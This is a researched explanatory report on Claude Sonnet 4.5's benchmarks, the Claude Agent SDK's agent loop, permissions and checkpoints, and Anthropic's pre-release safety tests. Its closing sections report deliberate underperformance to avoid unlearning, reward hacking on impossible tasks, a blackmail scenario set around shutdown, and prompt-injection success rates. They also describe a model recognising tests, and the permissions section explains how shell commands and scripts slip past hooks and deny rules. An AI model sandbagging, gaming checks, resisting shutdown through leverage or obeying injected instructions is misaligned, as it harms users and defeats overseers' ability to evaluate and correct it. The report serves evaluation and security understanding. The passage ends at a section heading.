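# Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Haiku 4.5

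## The release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its coding and computer-use results

The American company Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large language model, on 29 September 2025. Anthropic aimed it at programming, operating computers and running agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a command line or a file editor, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it judges the job finished. The software around the model, known as a harness or scaffold, runs the loop, supplies the tools, enforces permissions and manages what the model sees.

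Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and developers pay by the token. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Sonnet 4.5's context window was normally 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 words. An agent can fill this window on a long job, since every file it opens and every error message it receives takes up space.

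Anthropic launched Claude Code, its coding harness, early in 2025. It released Claude Sonnet 4 and the larger, more expensive Claude Opus 4 in May, and Opus 4.1 in August. With Sonnet 4.5, the cheaper Sonnet line overtook Opus. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, called it "the best coding model in the world" and the company's most aligned model so far. The price was the same as Sonnet 4's, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so a session with two million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens costs $7.50 before discounts. On the same day, Anthropic released the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents on the same infrastructure as Claude Code, and version 2.0 of Claude Code, which could save checkpoints and roll back to them.

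### What 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified means

The coding claim rested on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after engineers had gone through 1,699 problems from an older collection, three reviewers to each, and thrown out those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the grading is automatic. One attempt runs like this:

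1. The harness gives the model the text of the bug report and a copy of the project as it stood before anyone fixed the bug.
2. The model looks through the code, edits it and runs whatever checks it likes. In the minimal harness that Anthropic described for an earlier Claude model, this goes on until the model decides it is done or runs out of context window.
3. The grader applies the model's change and runs two sets of tests that the model has never seen. One set fails on the original code and passes once the bug is properly fixed. The other passes both before and after, and catches damage to the rest of the project.
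4. The attempt counts only if every test in both sets passes. There is no partial credit.

Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%, or 386 of the 500 tasks. Anthropic reported in its method notes that this was the average of ten trials on the full set, and that the model had two tools, a command line and a file editor. Anthropic also added a line to the prompt telling the model to use its tools as much as possible, "ideally more than 100 times", and to write its own tests before attempting the fix. In the launch comparison chart, which the blogger Kellogg (2025) copied out, Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex both scored 74.5% and Sonnet 4 scored 72.7%. Sonnet 4.5 therefore led its nearest rivals by 13 or 14 tasks.

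Anthropic also published a higher score of 82.0%, or 410 tasks. For this score, the model made several attempts at each problem in parallel. Anthropic discarded the attempts that broke tests already visible in the project, then used an internal scoring model to pick the best of the rest. It did not use the hidden tests to choose. Anthropic did not give the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot calculate what the extra 24 tasks cost. Ordinary customers don't have the scoring model and usually have no reason to pay for several attempts at the same bug, so 77.2% is the relevant score for someone who runs the model once.

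The headline score also averages over tasks of very different difficulty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports the company's safety and capability tests, includes a separate result for the 45 tasks estimated to take an engineer more than an hour. Sonnet 4.5 solved an average of 20.4 of them over ten runs, or 45.3%. If it did equally well on those tasks in the headline trials, about 366 of its 386 successes came from the other 455 tasks, where its success rate was 80%. Because the longer tasks make up only 9% of the test, a model could fail all of them and still score 91%.

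The headline score mostly reflects repairs that a competent engineer would finish within an hour. It is much higher than the chance that Sonnet 4.5 would complete an afternoon's work. Anthropic had set 50% on the hard subset as a checkpoint for autonomy, and the model missed it by about two tasks. It is also unclear whether Sonnet 4.5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.1, on that subset. Opus 4.1 solved 18.4 of the 42 problems used in earlier system cards, three fewer than the 45 used for Sonnet 4.5. If the 45 include those 42, Opus 4.1 would have scored between 41% and 48% on the larger set, depending on its results on the other three.

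Code can pass the SWE-bench tests and still not be good enough for a project to accept. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, or proposed changes, without knowing their origin. Sonnet 4.5 was the newest of the five models in the sample. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes that their projects had in fact merged. Even after METR adjusted for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the automatic grader does not measure. METR cautioned that the agents had one try and no feedback, whereas a human contributor revises after review, and that better prompting might remove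 many of the complaints.

The same study gives an idea of how much the harness matters. METR took its patches from runs by the research group Epoch AI, where 63 of Sonnet 4.5's patches for the 95 sampled bugs had passed the tests. That implies a pass rate of about 66%, well below Anthropic's figure, on bugs that METR found representative of the whole set.

### Computer use

For computer use, Anthropic cited OSWorld, a test that XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024. Each task opens a virtual machine running Ubuntu Linux and gives the model an instruction, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. The model receives an image of the screen, or a structured text description of it, and replies with short pieces of Python that move the mouse and press keys. When the model stops, a script scores the task by comparing the state of the machine with a target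 state, regardless of the steps the model took.

Sonnet 4.5 completed 61.4% of the *OSWorld* tasks, up from 42.2% for Sonnet 4. On the 361 tasks that most evaluators use (eight more need a Google Drive account), that is about 222 tasks compared with 152. Sonnet 4.5 scored about 11 points below the human success rate of 72.36% given on the *OSWorld* project page. This gap is approximate because the human testers, who were college students, worked on the 2024 tasks, and XLANG Lab rewrote most of the instructions in July 2025. According to Anthropic's notes, the company used the revised version for all its scores, so the revisions should not explain the improvement from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5.

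A single OSWorld percentage can't show how much of the jump came from better use of a screen and how much from better programming. Epoch AI went through every task and found most of them simple. The majority take fewer than ten clicks or keystrokes, the median is six, and only about 12% take more than twenty. People needed a median of two minutes per task. About 15% of the tasks require only a text terminal, and in another 30% a model can replace much of the pointing and clicking with a script. Epoch AI saw Sonnet 4 do this when it installed Python packages for handling spreadsheets in a task that involved pulling contact details out of a set of documents. A model that had only become a better programmer would therefore gain on OSWorld without getting better at using a screen.

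Epoch AI also judged about 10% of the tasks to be seriously broken, which it considered normal for an AI benchmark. Roughly another 10% depend on live websites and may get harder or easier as those change. Many instructions were so vague that the hardest part was guessing what they meant. Epoch's two reviewers disagreed about whether "align the first textbox" referred to the box or the text inside it. These problems could account for a difference of two or three points between rival models, but not for an improvement of 19 points.

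### "More than 30 hours"

Anthropic's launch post also said the company had observed Sonnet 4.5 "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks", a claim that was repeated more widely than any of the scores. In a customer testimonial on the same page, iGent AI, a company that builds coding agents, credited the model with "30+ hours of autonomous coding". Both companies had an interest in the product's success, and neither named the project, described the harness, gave the number of failed runs, or reported whether anyone had tested the resulting code. The claim is believable, since a harness can keep a model running for as long as someone pays for tokens, but it is weak evidence of the model's ability.

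The 30-hour figure is also easy to confuse with the time horizon, which METR measures under controlled conditions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and METR warns against reading the horizon as the time an agent can work alone. METR also counts a thousand one-hour problems done in a row as one-hour problems, so an agent can be busy for 30 hours without completing anything a person would call a 30-hour task.

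METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 122 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 59 to 252 minutes. The other models from the summer of 2025 had similar time horizons on the same tasks.

| Model | 50% time horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 | 38–132 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 | 56–215 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 59–252 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 68–281 |

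The intervals overlap so much that the order means little. When METR ran the same tasks on different evaluation software, its estimate for Sonnet 4.5 rose to 164 minutes, with an interval from 71 to 437. Even the top of that range is only a little over seven hours. Opus 4 had shown a similar gap between Anthropic's claim and METR's estimate. Anthropic presented it in May as able to work for about seven hours, while METR put its horizon at 86 minutes.

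The two-hour figure is for software tasks. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, which would mean one to three minutes for Sonnet 4.5. That is consistent with the model completing three fifths of OSWorld, where the median task takes a person two minutes.

METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gave time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That is about thirteen times the 122 minutes measured fourteen months earlier, but the comparison is only rough because the newer figures come from newer and harder tasks.

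### Was it the best coding model?

Early users outside Anthropic mostly agreed with the company's description of the model, with reservations. The independent developer Simon Willison tried it on the day of release on his own command-line tool, LLM. He had the model design and write a way for conversations to branch, with new commands and documentation, and thought Anthropic's description was probably right for the time being. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, compared Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5-Codex. In one task, the models had to reorganise a small Python program for matrix arithmetic without changing its behaviour, and Sonnet 4.5 passed while GPT-5-Codex failed. These were individual trials, so they are better evidence of what working with the model was like than of how it ranked against others.

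The doubts were about how far the lead extended. A week after the launch, Buntz (2025), in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 pushes coding SOTA, but its physics intuition still lags*, accepted the coding lead but found the model weaker at reasoning about physical situations. Kellogg read Anthropic's own chart as showing that GPT-5 was very strong in mathematics without tools and in visual reasoning. GPT-5 was also nominally ahead on METR's tasks, which are largely programming. "Best coding model in the world" fairly described the SWE-bench Verified table in late September 2025, but the margin there was small and the claim did not hold on every measure of programming.

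### What became of the two tests

The table then lost much of its authority. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of those audited. The most common fault was that the tests required details the bug report never mentioned. For example, one problem's tests fail any solution that lacks a function called `get_annotation`, a name that a programmer working from the report has no reason to choose. In other problems, the tests covered additional bugs that the description left out.

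That share is 82 problems, which leaves 418 if all the problems OpenAI did not audit are sound. Sonnet 4.5 solved 410 in its best result, which used parallel attempts. A model can pass a faulty problem by luck or because it has seen the answer, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. OpenAI did not test Sonnet 4.5 for this, but the model's training data ran to July 2025, long after the problems and their solutions had become public, so some exposure is likely. Scores near the top of the test had come to depend partly on what a model had memorised.

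OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, which had led the rankings for most of the test's history, but it had created the benchmark it was criticising, and it published worked examples that anyone can check. Epoch AI still documents the test in *SWE-bench Verified*, using 484 of the problems and a harness that it upgraded substantially in February 2026, so scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable. SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended, quickly became less useful too. The best pass rate on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI reported that about 30% of its tasks were also broken.

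OSWorld leaves little room for further improvement if Epoch AI's estimate of broken tasks still holds. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official standings from 7 August 2026, lists the leading system at 90.2%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in a single run, without the option of writing code instead of clicking. Both scores are far above the human baseline, which Sonnet 4.5 had not reached.

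XLANG Lab has built a successor to OSWorld with much longer tasks. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, compared with two minutes in the original. In the August 2026 results on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, Claude Opus 5 leads, completing 44.33% of tasks in full. Its average score with partial credit is 77.67%, so it does most of the work on many of the tasks it fails.

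## How the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Code 2.0 run an agent

The Claude Agent SDK (software development kit) was previously called the Claude Code SDK. Anthropic renamed it because, by September 2025, developers were using it for more than programming. Anthropic's announcement mentioned agents for financial compliance and cybersecurity as well as debugging. Thariq Shihipar's *Building Agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (2025), an engineering post the company published the same day, explained why one harness could serve all these uses. Anthropic had given the model the files and terminal a programmer uses, and these also let it read spreadsheets, search the web or draw charts.

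### What a developer gets

Developers can also call the model directly. Their program sends the conversation so far to the model through Anthropic's API and receives either an answer or a request to use a tool. The program has to run the tool itself, add the result to the conversation, send everything back and decide when to stop. The SDK runs this loop for the developer. Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* describes it as a Python and TypeScript library that runs inside the developer's own process, with the tools and context management of Claude Code. In a talk published by AI Engineer, an Anthropic speaker called the loop "surprisingly complex to maintain" for teams that had written their own.

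Developers must still host an agent of this kind on a machine or in a container and secure it, because it needs a shell and a file system, as the speaker acknowledged in Shihipar (2025), *Claude Agent SDK [Full Workshop]*. The developer Armin Ronacher was more sceptical of agent SDKs in general. In *Agent Design Is Still Hard* (2025), he reported that their abstractions break once an agent makes real use of tools, and that caching works better when developers manage it themselves.

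Anthropic later added Managed Agents, a hosted alternative in which Anthropic runs both the agent and its sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works. It announced built-in memory for the service in April 2026, and self-hosted sandboxes and multi-agent orchestration in May.

Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service cover the SDK, even when it is part of a product that a developer sells to others. Such a product must use an API key. Without Anthropic's approval, it can't let customers log in with their Claude accounts and use their own usage limits, so the developer normally pays for the tokens.

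### A failing test, step by step

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a session that starts with the prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts":

1. The SDK sends the model the prompt, along with its standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools and any earlier conversation.
2. The model requests the shell tool, Bash, with the command `npm test`. The harness checks that the agent has permission, runs the command and returns the output, which shows three failures.
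3. The model asks to read `auth.ts` and its test file, and the harness returns their contents.
4. The model requests an edit to `auth.ts` and then a second run of the tests. All three pass.
5. The model replies in plain text, with no tool request. The harness treats this as the end and hands back the text, the token count, the cost and a session ID for resuming later.

Anthropic counts this as four turns, three of which use tools. A developer can cap the number of tool-using turns or the money spent, and a cap of two turns would have stopped this session before the edit. Neither cap is set by default, so a vague request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time.

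The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not the bug is gone. If the model wrongly concluded that it had fixed the tests, the SDK would still label the result `success`, because that label only means the loop finished normally. A developer who needs more assurance has to run the tests separately or make the harness reject a final answer until they pass.

The built-in tools read, write and edit files, find files by name or content, run shell commands, and search and fetch web pages. Others let the model start subagents or ask the user a question. Developers can add their own tools or connect outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to software. When the model requests several tools at once, the harness can run read-only tools in parallel, but it runs edits and shell commands one at a time so that they don't conflict.

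### Anthropic's advice: gather context, act, verify

Shihipar's post described an agent's work as a cycle of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. In the example, the model gathers context when it runs the tests and reads the files, acts when it edits, and verifies when it runs the tests again. The model chooses each step, and the SDK doesn't impose this order. The developer's job is to give the model good ways to search and to check its work.

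Shihipar recommended starting with ordinary file search, in which the agent looks through folders and uses commands such as `grep` to find exact text patterns. The alternative, semantic search, cuts the material into pieces beforehand, turns each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the pieces closest to a query. The post described semantic search as faster but less accurate, harder to maintain and less transparent. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) added that a semantic search index goes out of date, so a search may return a function that the team renamed two weeks earlier. It also acknowledged that using file search to look for a vague pattern across a billion lines of code would exhaust the context window before the work began.

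Later research only partly supports this advice. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Aktas, 2026) compared semantic search with file search by a subagent. Semantic search answered 65.2% of questions correctly, against 46.2% for the subagent, at less than half the cost per correct answer. However, 41.8% of the subagent design's failures, or about 22 of every 100 questions, occurred at the hand-off between the main agent and the subagent. This is more than the 19-point gap between the two methods, so the result is evidence against delegating the search at least as much as against `grep`. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) tested both kinds of search in Claude Code, two rival coding tools and a custom harness, and found that their effectiveness changed with the harness even when the text stayed the same. Developers therefore have to test both on their own application.

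The advice on checking an agent's work has held up better. sammcj's guide, *Claude Agent SDK*, lists three methods: fixed rules, visual feedback and a second model as judge. A rule might require that code compile or that an email address be valid. Visual feedback might be a screenshot of a web page the model has just built. In his workshop, Shihipar ranked fixed rules ahead of review by a model wherever the rules are clear. He suggested that a reviewing model start with a fresh context, because one that has read the whole history may repeat the first agent's mistakes. He also thought that whether a job suits an agent depends partly on how well the results can be checked. Programmers can compile and run code, but research offers little to check beyond the citations.

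### Permissions and hooks

A model with a shell can delete files or send data elsewhere, so the harness checks each tool request before running it. The current order, as Anthropic documents it, has six steps:

1. **Hooks**, which are pieces of the developer's own code, can block the call.
2. **Deny rules** block every call they match, whatever the other settings.
3. **Ask rules** send matching calls to the developer's approval function, which can put the question to a person.
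4. **The permission mode** may settle the matter. `acceptEdits` approves file edits within the working folder, and `bypassPermissions` approves nearly everything.
5. **Allow rules** approve the calls they match. Some harmless calls, such as reading a file in the working folder, pass here without a rule.
6. **The approval function** decides whatever is left. If the developer hasn't supplied one, the harness refuses the call.

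Suppose the developer of the test-fixing agent allows shell commands that begin with `npm` and leaves the mode at its default. Step 5 allows the test run and the file reads, but the edit goes on to step 6. With no approval function, the harness blocks the edit and returns the refusal to the model as the tool's result. The model then usually tries something else or reports that it can't continue. To run this agent unattended, the developer would also have to allow edits.

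Because of this order, allowing only `Read` also doesn't limit the agent to reading files in `bypassPermissions` mode. The harness approves shell commands and edits at step 4, before it checks the allow list, and only a deny rule or a hook would reliably stop them. In a newer `auto` mode, a separate model reviews actions such as shell commands and network requests. This reduces the number of questions to the user, but it replaces a fixed rule with a judgement that can be wrong.

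Hooks run at set points, such as before a tool call, after one, or when the agent finishes. They can block a call, change its input or add information for the model. A hook runs every time its conditions are met, whereas the model may not follow an instruction in the prompt. But those conditions can miss cases. In Anthropic's example, a hook protects a file of passwords by checking the `Write` and `Edit` tools, so it doesn't run if the model writes to the file with a shell command. If a hook crashes before a tool call, the call still proceeds to the normal permission checks, unless the developer has chosen a recently added option to block it.

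Deny rules have a similar limit. A rule against writing to a folder covers the file tools and recognisable shell commands, but a script that the agent runs can still open the files itself. A sandbox covers such scripts too, because the operating system limits the files and network connections available to the agent and anything it starts. Sandboxes also limit the damage from prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hostile instructions, if the model follows them. *Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic's engineering post on making Claude Code more secure and autonomous, was published on 20 October 2025, three weeks after the SDK.

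### Subagents

A subagent is a separate model instance, with its own context window, that handles part of a task for the main agent. According to Anthropic, the only information it normally gets from the main conversation is its written instructions, and it returns only its final message. For example, a subagent could read forty files to find where a program checks passwords and return one paragraph, so that only the paragraph is added to the main agent's context. Several subagents can work at the same time, and a developer can give each one fewer tools or a cheaper model, such as Haiku 4.5.

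This design can also lose information when the agents hand off work. If the main agent leaves an important detail out of its instructions, the subagent can't look it up in the conversation, and if the subagent leaves a doubt out of its short report, the main agent never sees it. Aktas found that hand-off failures were usually silent and ended in a fluent, confident, wrong answer. Current versions of the SDK partly address this with the fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the conversation, but a fork saves less context.

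Subagents can start their own subagents, so one prompt may grow into a tree of agents that each add to the cost. Developers can now limit how deep the tree goes, how many agents run at once and how much the query may cost in total.

### Fitting a long task into the context window

When the context window is nearly full, the SDK compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a summary. This lets the agent continue, but the summary may omit an instruction from the first message. Anthropic therefore advises developers to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a file the harness includes with every request. Developers can also use this file to list what a summary must keep, such as the goal, the files changed and the latest test results.

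Agent Skills, which Anthropic introduced on 16 October 2025, also save space. A skill is a package of instructions for one kind of task, such as a security review. The model sees a short description at the start and loads the rest only when needed.

On the day it released Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also added two features to its API, which developers could use without the SDK. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* introduced context editing, which removes old tool results, and the memory tool, which lets the model keep notes in files outside the context window. According to *Context editing*, the API currently starts clearing old tool results by default once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and keeps the three most recent.

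An agent might start with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions. Each tool call might add 500 tokens for the request and 9,500 for the result, such as a long file.

| Point in the task | Tokens in context |
|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 |
| After 9 calls | 100,000 |
| After 10 calls | 110,000 |
| After the API clears the 7 oldest results | 43,500 |

The tenth call takes the prompt over the threshold. The API removes seven results, or 66,500 tokens, and leaves a short placeholder for each (the table leaves out the placeholders). The prompt still shows that the model read the seven files, but no longer includes their contents. Without clearing, the nineteenth call would have filled Sonnet 4.5's 200,000-token window.

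If the agent needs one of the seven files again, it has to reread it. The memory tool helps because the model can record what it found before the API removes the file, for example that the fault lies in the function that checks expiry dates. The notes are in a folder on the developer's own storage and remain available in later conversations.

Clearing also interferes with prompt caching, in which the API reuses its work on the unchanged opening of a prompt and charges less for it. Removing an old result changes that opening, so the developer pays to cache the new version. Developers can set a minimum amount to clear each time, so that the API doesn't break the cache to save a few hundred tokens. For most long conversations, Anthropic now recommends server-side compaction, in which the API does the summarising, and suggests context editing only for cases that need finer control.

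Anthropic tested the two features on an internal set of multi-step search tasks. Context editing alone improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and adding the memory tool raised the improvement to 39%. In a separate 100-turn web search test, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have failed when the context ran out.

The size of these gains is hard to judge because Anthropic gave no baseline score or number of tasks and didn't say whether the percentages were relative. If the agent had solved 40 of 100 tasks before, a relative gain of 39% would bring it to about 56, whereas a gain of 39 percentage points would bring it to 79. Anthropic also reported no result for the memory tool alone and no comparison with compaction, the obvious alternative. The 84% saving in tokens overstates the likely saving in money, because caching had often already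 made the cleared tokens cheap. Web search also favours clearing, since an agent seldom needs an old page of results again, whereas a programmer's agent is more likely to return to a file it read an hour earlier.

### Checkpoints and what they miss

Checkpoints, the main new safety feature of Claude Code 2.0, let the user undo mistakes. As Anthropic described it at launch, the system saved the state of the code before each change, and the user could press Escape twice or type `/rewind` to restore the code, the conversation or both. Restoring only the code lets the model try again with the failed attempt still in the conversation. The user can also restore only the conversation, to remove an unproductive discussion but keep the edits.

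The checkpoint system tracks changes that the model makes with its file-editing tools. It doesn't track changes made by shell commands or by the user, and Anthropic recommended using it alongside version control, software that records successive versions of a project. Anthropic notes that current versions also don't restore edits made by most subagents. The SDK has the same feature, which also doesn't track changes made by shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*.

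The gap matters most when the agent runs unattended. Suppose an agent renames a column in a database. It edits two files with the editing tool, uses a shell command to replace the old name in fifty more, and runs a script that changes the database itself. Rewinding restores the two files but not the other changes, so the project is left in a state it was never in before and probably doesn't work. A person at the keyboard might notice the shell command and stop it. After an overnight run, someone would first have to find out which changes the rewind had missed.

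Claude Code now creates a checkpoint with each user prompt. An agent that works for hours on a single prompt so has only one checkpoint, from before it started, and rewinding to it discards all the agent's tracked edits, including the good ones. For runs close to the 30 hours Anthropic advertised, the practical safeguards are regular commits to version control and a disposable copy of any database or other system the agent can change.

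### How much of the gain came from the harness?

Because Anthropic released the model and the new software together, early users couldn't easily tell which had caused the improvements they saw. The Sonnet 4.5 system card reports a survey of seven Anthropic researchers who had used the model. Four of them credited most of their productivity boost to Claude Code rather than the new model.

Seven people are too few for a reliable estimate, and all worked for the company that makes both products. They were also judging their own productivity, which is hard to do accurately. Claude Code was already several months old, so their answers don't isolate the effect of version 2.0. The answers may mostly reflect the effect of having a coding agent at all, which would be larger than the difference between two successive models in the same agent.

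Even so, the answer is notable because it went against the launch's emphasis on the model. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the software and configuration around the model determine how Claude Code performs "more than the model alone", although it gave no measurements and had a commercial interest in customers investing in that setup. Separating the two effects would require running Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks in both the old and new versions of Claude Code. Anthropic's launch announcements included no such comparison.

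## Safety tests before release, and a model that recognised them as tests

Permissions and sandboxes limit what an agent can do, but Anthropic also had to decide whether the model was safe to release. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic grades the safeguards a model needs by AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. ASL-4 covers models that could give such help to states and groups with similar resources.

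Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it. Sonnet 4.5 had beaten Opus 4.1, an ASL-3 model, on many tests, and Anthropic could not clearly rule out the risks that ASL-3 addresses. The most visible protection is a set of classifiers that screen conversations, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Sonnet 4.5: System Card and Alignment* (2025).

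In most of the tests behind this decision, Anthropic concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability if it scores below a threshold. A score above the threshold means only that the test can't rule the ability out.

Anthropic wanted its tests of AI research to show that Sonnet 4.5 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company, but the results were mixed. In one task, Sonnet 4.5 had to speed up a program that trains a small language model. It made the program 5.5 times faster on average, above the threshold of 4 set by an expert's solution and Opus 4.1's 2.5. On a second set of tests, based on scaled-down projects from Anthropic's own research, it scored 0.514, below the threshold of 0.6 and barely above Opus 4.1's 0.507.

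Anthropic relied on the second result and on its survey of seven researchers, none of whom thought the model could do a junior researcher's job. Six of them estimated their productivity gain, and the median was 25%, well below the tripling Anthropic had set as its limit. This makes the conclusion fairly secure, although Anthropic chose the 0.6 threshold itself and called the line between weak and strong performance subjective.

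The conclusion also assumes that the model was trying to do well. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, examined an early version and found evidence that it deliberately underperformed when the context suggested that a high score would lead to "unlearning". Unlearning is the removal of some of a model's abilities. Anthropic reviewed a small sample from its own capability tests and found no sign of deception.

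### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means passing a task's checks through a shortcut instead of doing what was asked. For example, a model might write code that returns the expected answers to the visible tests but doesn't work on other inputs. On coding problems where earlier models had done this, Anthropic found reward hacking in 1% of Sonnet 4.5's attempts, compared with 14% for Sonnet 4.

Another set of tasks was impossible to complete honestly, so the model had to give up or cheat. Sonnet 4.5 cheated on 53% of them and Sonnet 4 on 70%. The rates fell to 20% and 28% when the prompt included instructions not to hard-code answers and to report an unreasonable task.

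Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4.5 was "half as likely" to hack the impossible tasks as previous models, but its own table shows a smaller difference. Sonnet 4.5's rate was about a quarter lower than Sonnet 4's, and even the models with the worst rate, 85%, hacked the tasks only 1.6 times as often as Sonnet 4.5. The average of all five measures in the table is about half as high for Sonnet 4.5 (15.4%) as for Opus 4.1 (about 31%).

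These rates come from tests designed to provoke cheating, and Anthropic warned against reading them as everyday rates. It ran the impossible tasks outside Claude Code, whose instructions make hacking less likely. As Mowshowitz argued, the practical risk for users is in jobs that may turn out to be impossible. An explicit instruction reduces cheating on such jobs, but the model still cheated on one impossible task in five.

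### Prompt injection

Anthropic also measured how often the model resisted instructions hidden in the material it was working on. One test email told the agent to forward the company's payroll to a stranger. The table gives the share of attacks that failed against the model alone and against the model with added classifiers that scan for injected instructions.

| Setting | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4 with classifiers | Sonnet 4.5 with classifiers |
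|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, chat and documents through MCP | 91.1% | 92.0% | 92.9% | 94.0% |
| Computer use | 74.3% | 78.0% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| Shell commands | 90.6% | 96.0% | 99.2% | 99.4% |

Sonnet 4.5 improved most clearly on shell commands, which Anthropic tested with 500 cases. About 20 attacks got past Sonnet 4.5 without classifiers, compared with 47 for Sonnet 4. With classifiers, the numbers fell to 3 and 4, so the choice of model hardly mattered. The other two sets had only 70 to 110 cases each, and the one-point difference on MCP amounts to about one case. Computer use remained the weak point, with roughly one attack in six succeeding despite the classifiers.

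The security company Gray Swan ran its own attacks on 23 models, and Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of successful injections. Mowshowitz still thought the results were too weak to justify letting an agent read untrusted material outside a sandbox, because attackers can try repeatedly and adapt. If each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success, as in the best row of the table, there is about a 45% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed.

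### Automated audits and the blackmail tests

Anthropic mostly used other models to look for misaligned behaviour, a broad label for helping with misuse or doing harm unprompted. An auditor based on Opus 4.1 received one of about 400 short scenario descriptions and acted it out over dozens of messages. In one, it posed as a Claude Code user who asked chemistry questions and gradually revealed that he was running a small methamphetamine lab. Another Opus 4.1 instance then graded the transcript. Sonnet 4.5's average score for misaligned behaviour was less than half that of Sonnet 4.

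A Claude model that grades another Claude model may share its blind spots. Anthropic therefore ran a smaller version of the test that also used models from OpenAI and Google as auditors and graders, and Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly better than GPT-5.

Some of the tests used handwritten scenarios. In the best known, the model works as an assistant at a fictional company, learns that it faces shutdown, and finds material it could use to blackmail an executive. Earlier Claude models and their competitors often blackmailed the executive. When Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts from the expanded suite, Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively twice, both times with extended thinking off.

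Those prompts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they were variants of three core scenarios. Anthropic acknowledged this two weeks later, when it withheld Haiku 4.5's full results on the suite because that model also recognised the tests. Mowshowitz found the sudden drop to nearly zero suspicious. Sonnet 4.5 could have read about the blackmail scenario in training, since its public data ran to July 2025 and Anthropic had introduced the scenario with Opus 4 in May. Mowshowitz dismissed this explanation because he believed the training data ended too early.

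### "I think you're testing me"

In one audit, a simulated user kept switching to the opposite political opinion as soon as the model replied. After the third switch, Sonnet 4.5 wrote, "I think you're testing me", and asked the user to be honest about what was going on. Anthropic found refusals or remarks of this kind in about 13% of the audit transcripts.

Outside testers saw the same tendency in their own scenarios:

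- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that an early version of the model mentioned being tested 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1.
- Apollo found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1.

Apollo also found no strategic deception, while comparison models had rates of up to 12% on some tasks. But in at least some cases the model was more honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and Apollo could not rule out that this suspicion had lowered the deception rate. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said he now mentally adds a caveat to every alignment score.

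The increase may reflect a greater readiness to mention tests more than a better ability to recognise them. When AISI asked the model directly whether a situation was a test or real use, it did no better than its predecessors. Earlier models may have recognised tests just as often without mentioning it.

Anthropic had tried to make its audits less obvious by having another model reject messages that would reveal the test. This cut evaluation awareness by about 25% and raised misaligned behaviour by about 5%. The rise in misaligned behaviour is small compared with the improvement over Sonnet 4, but the filter removed only the most blatant clues.

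### The steering experiment

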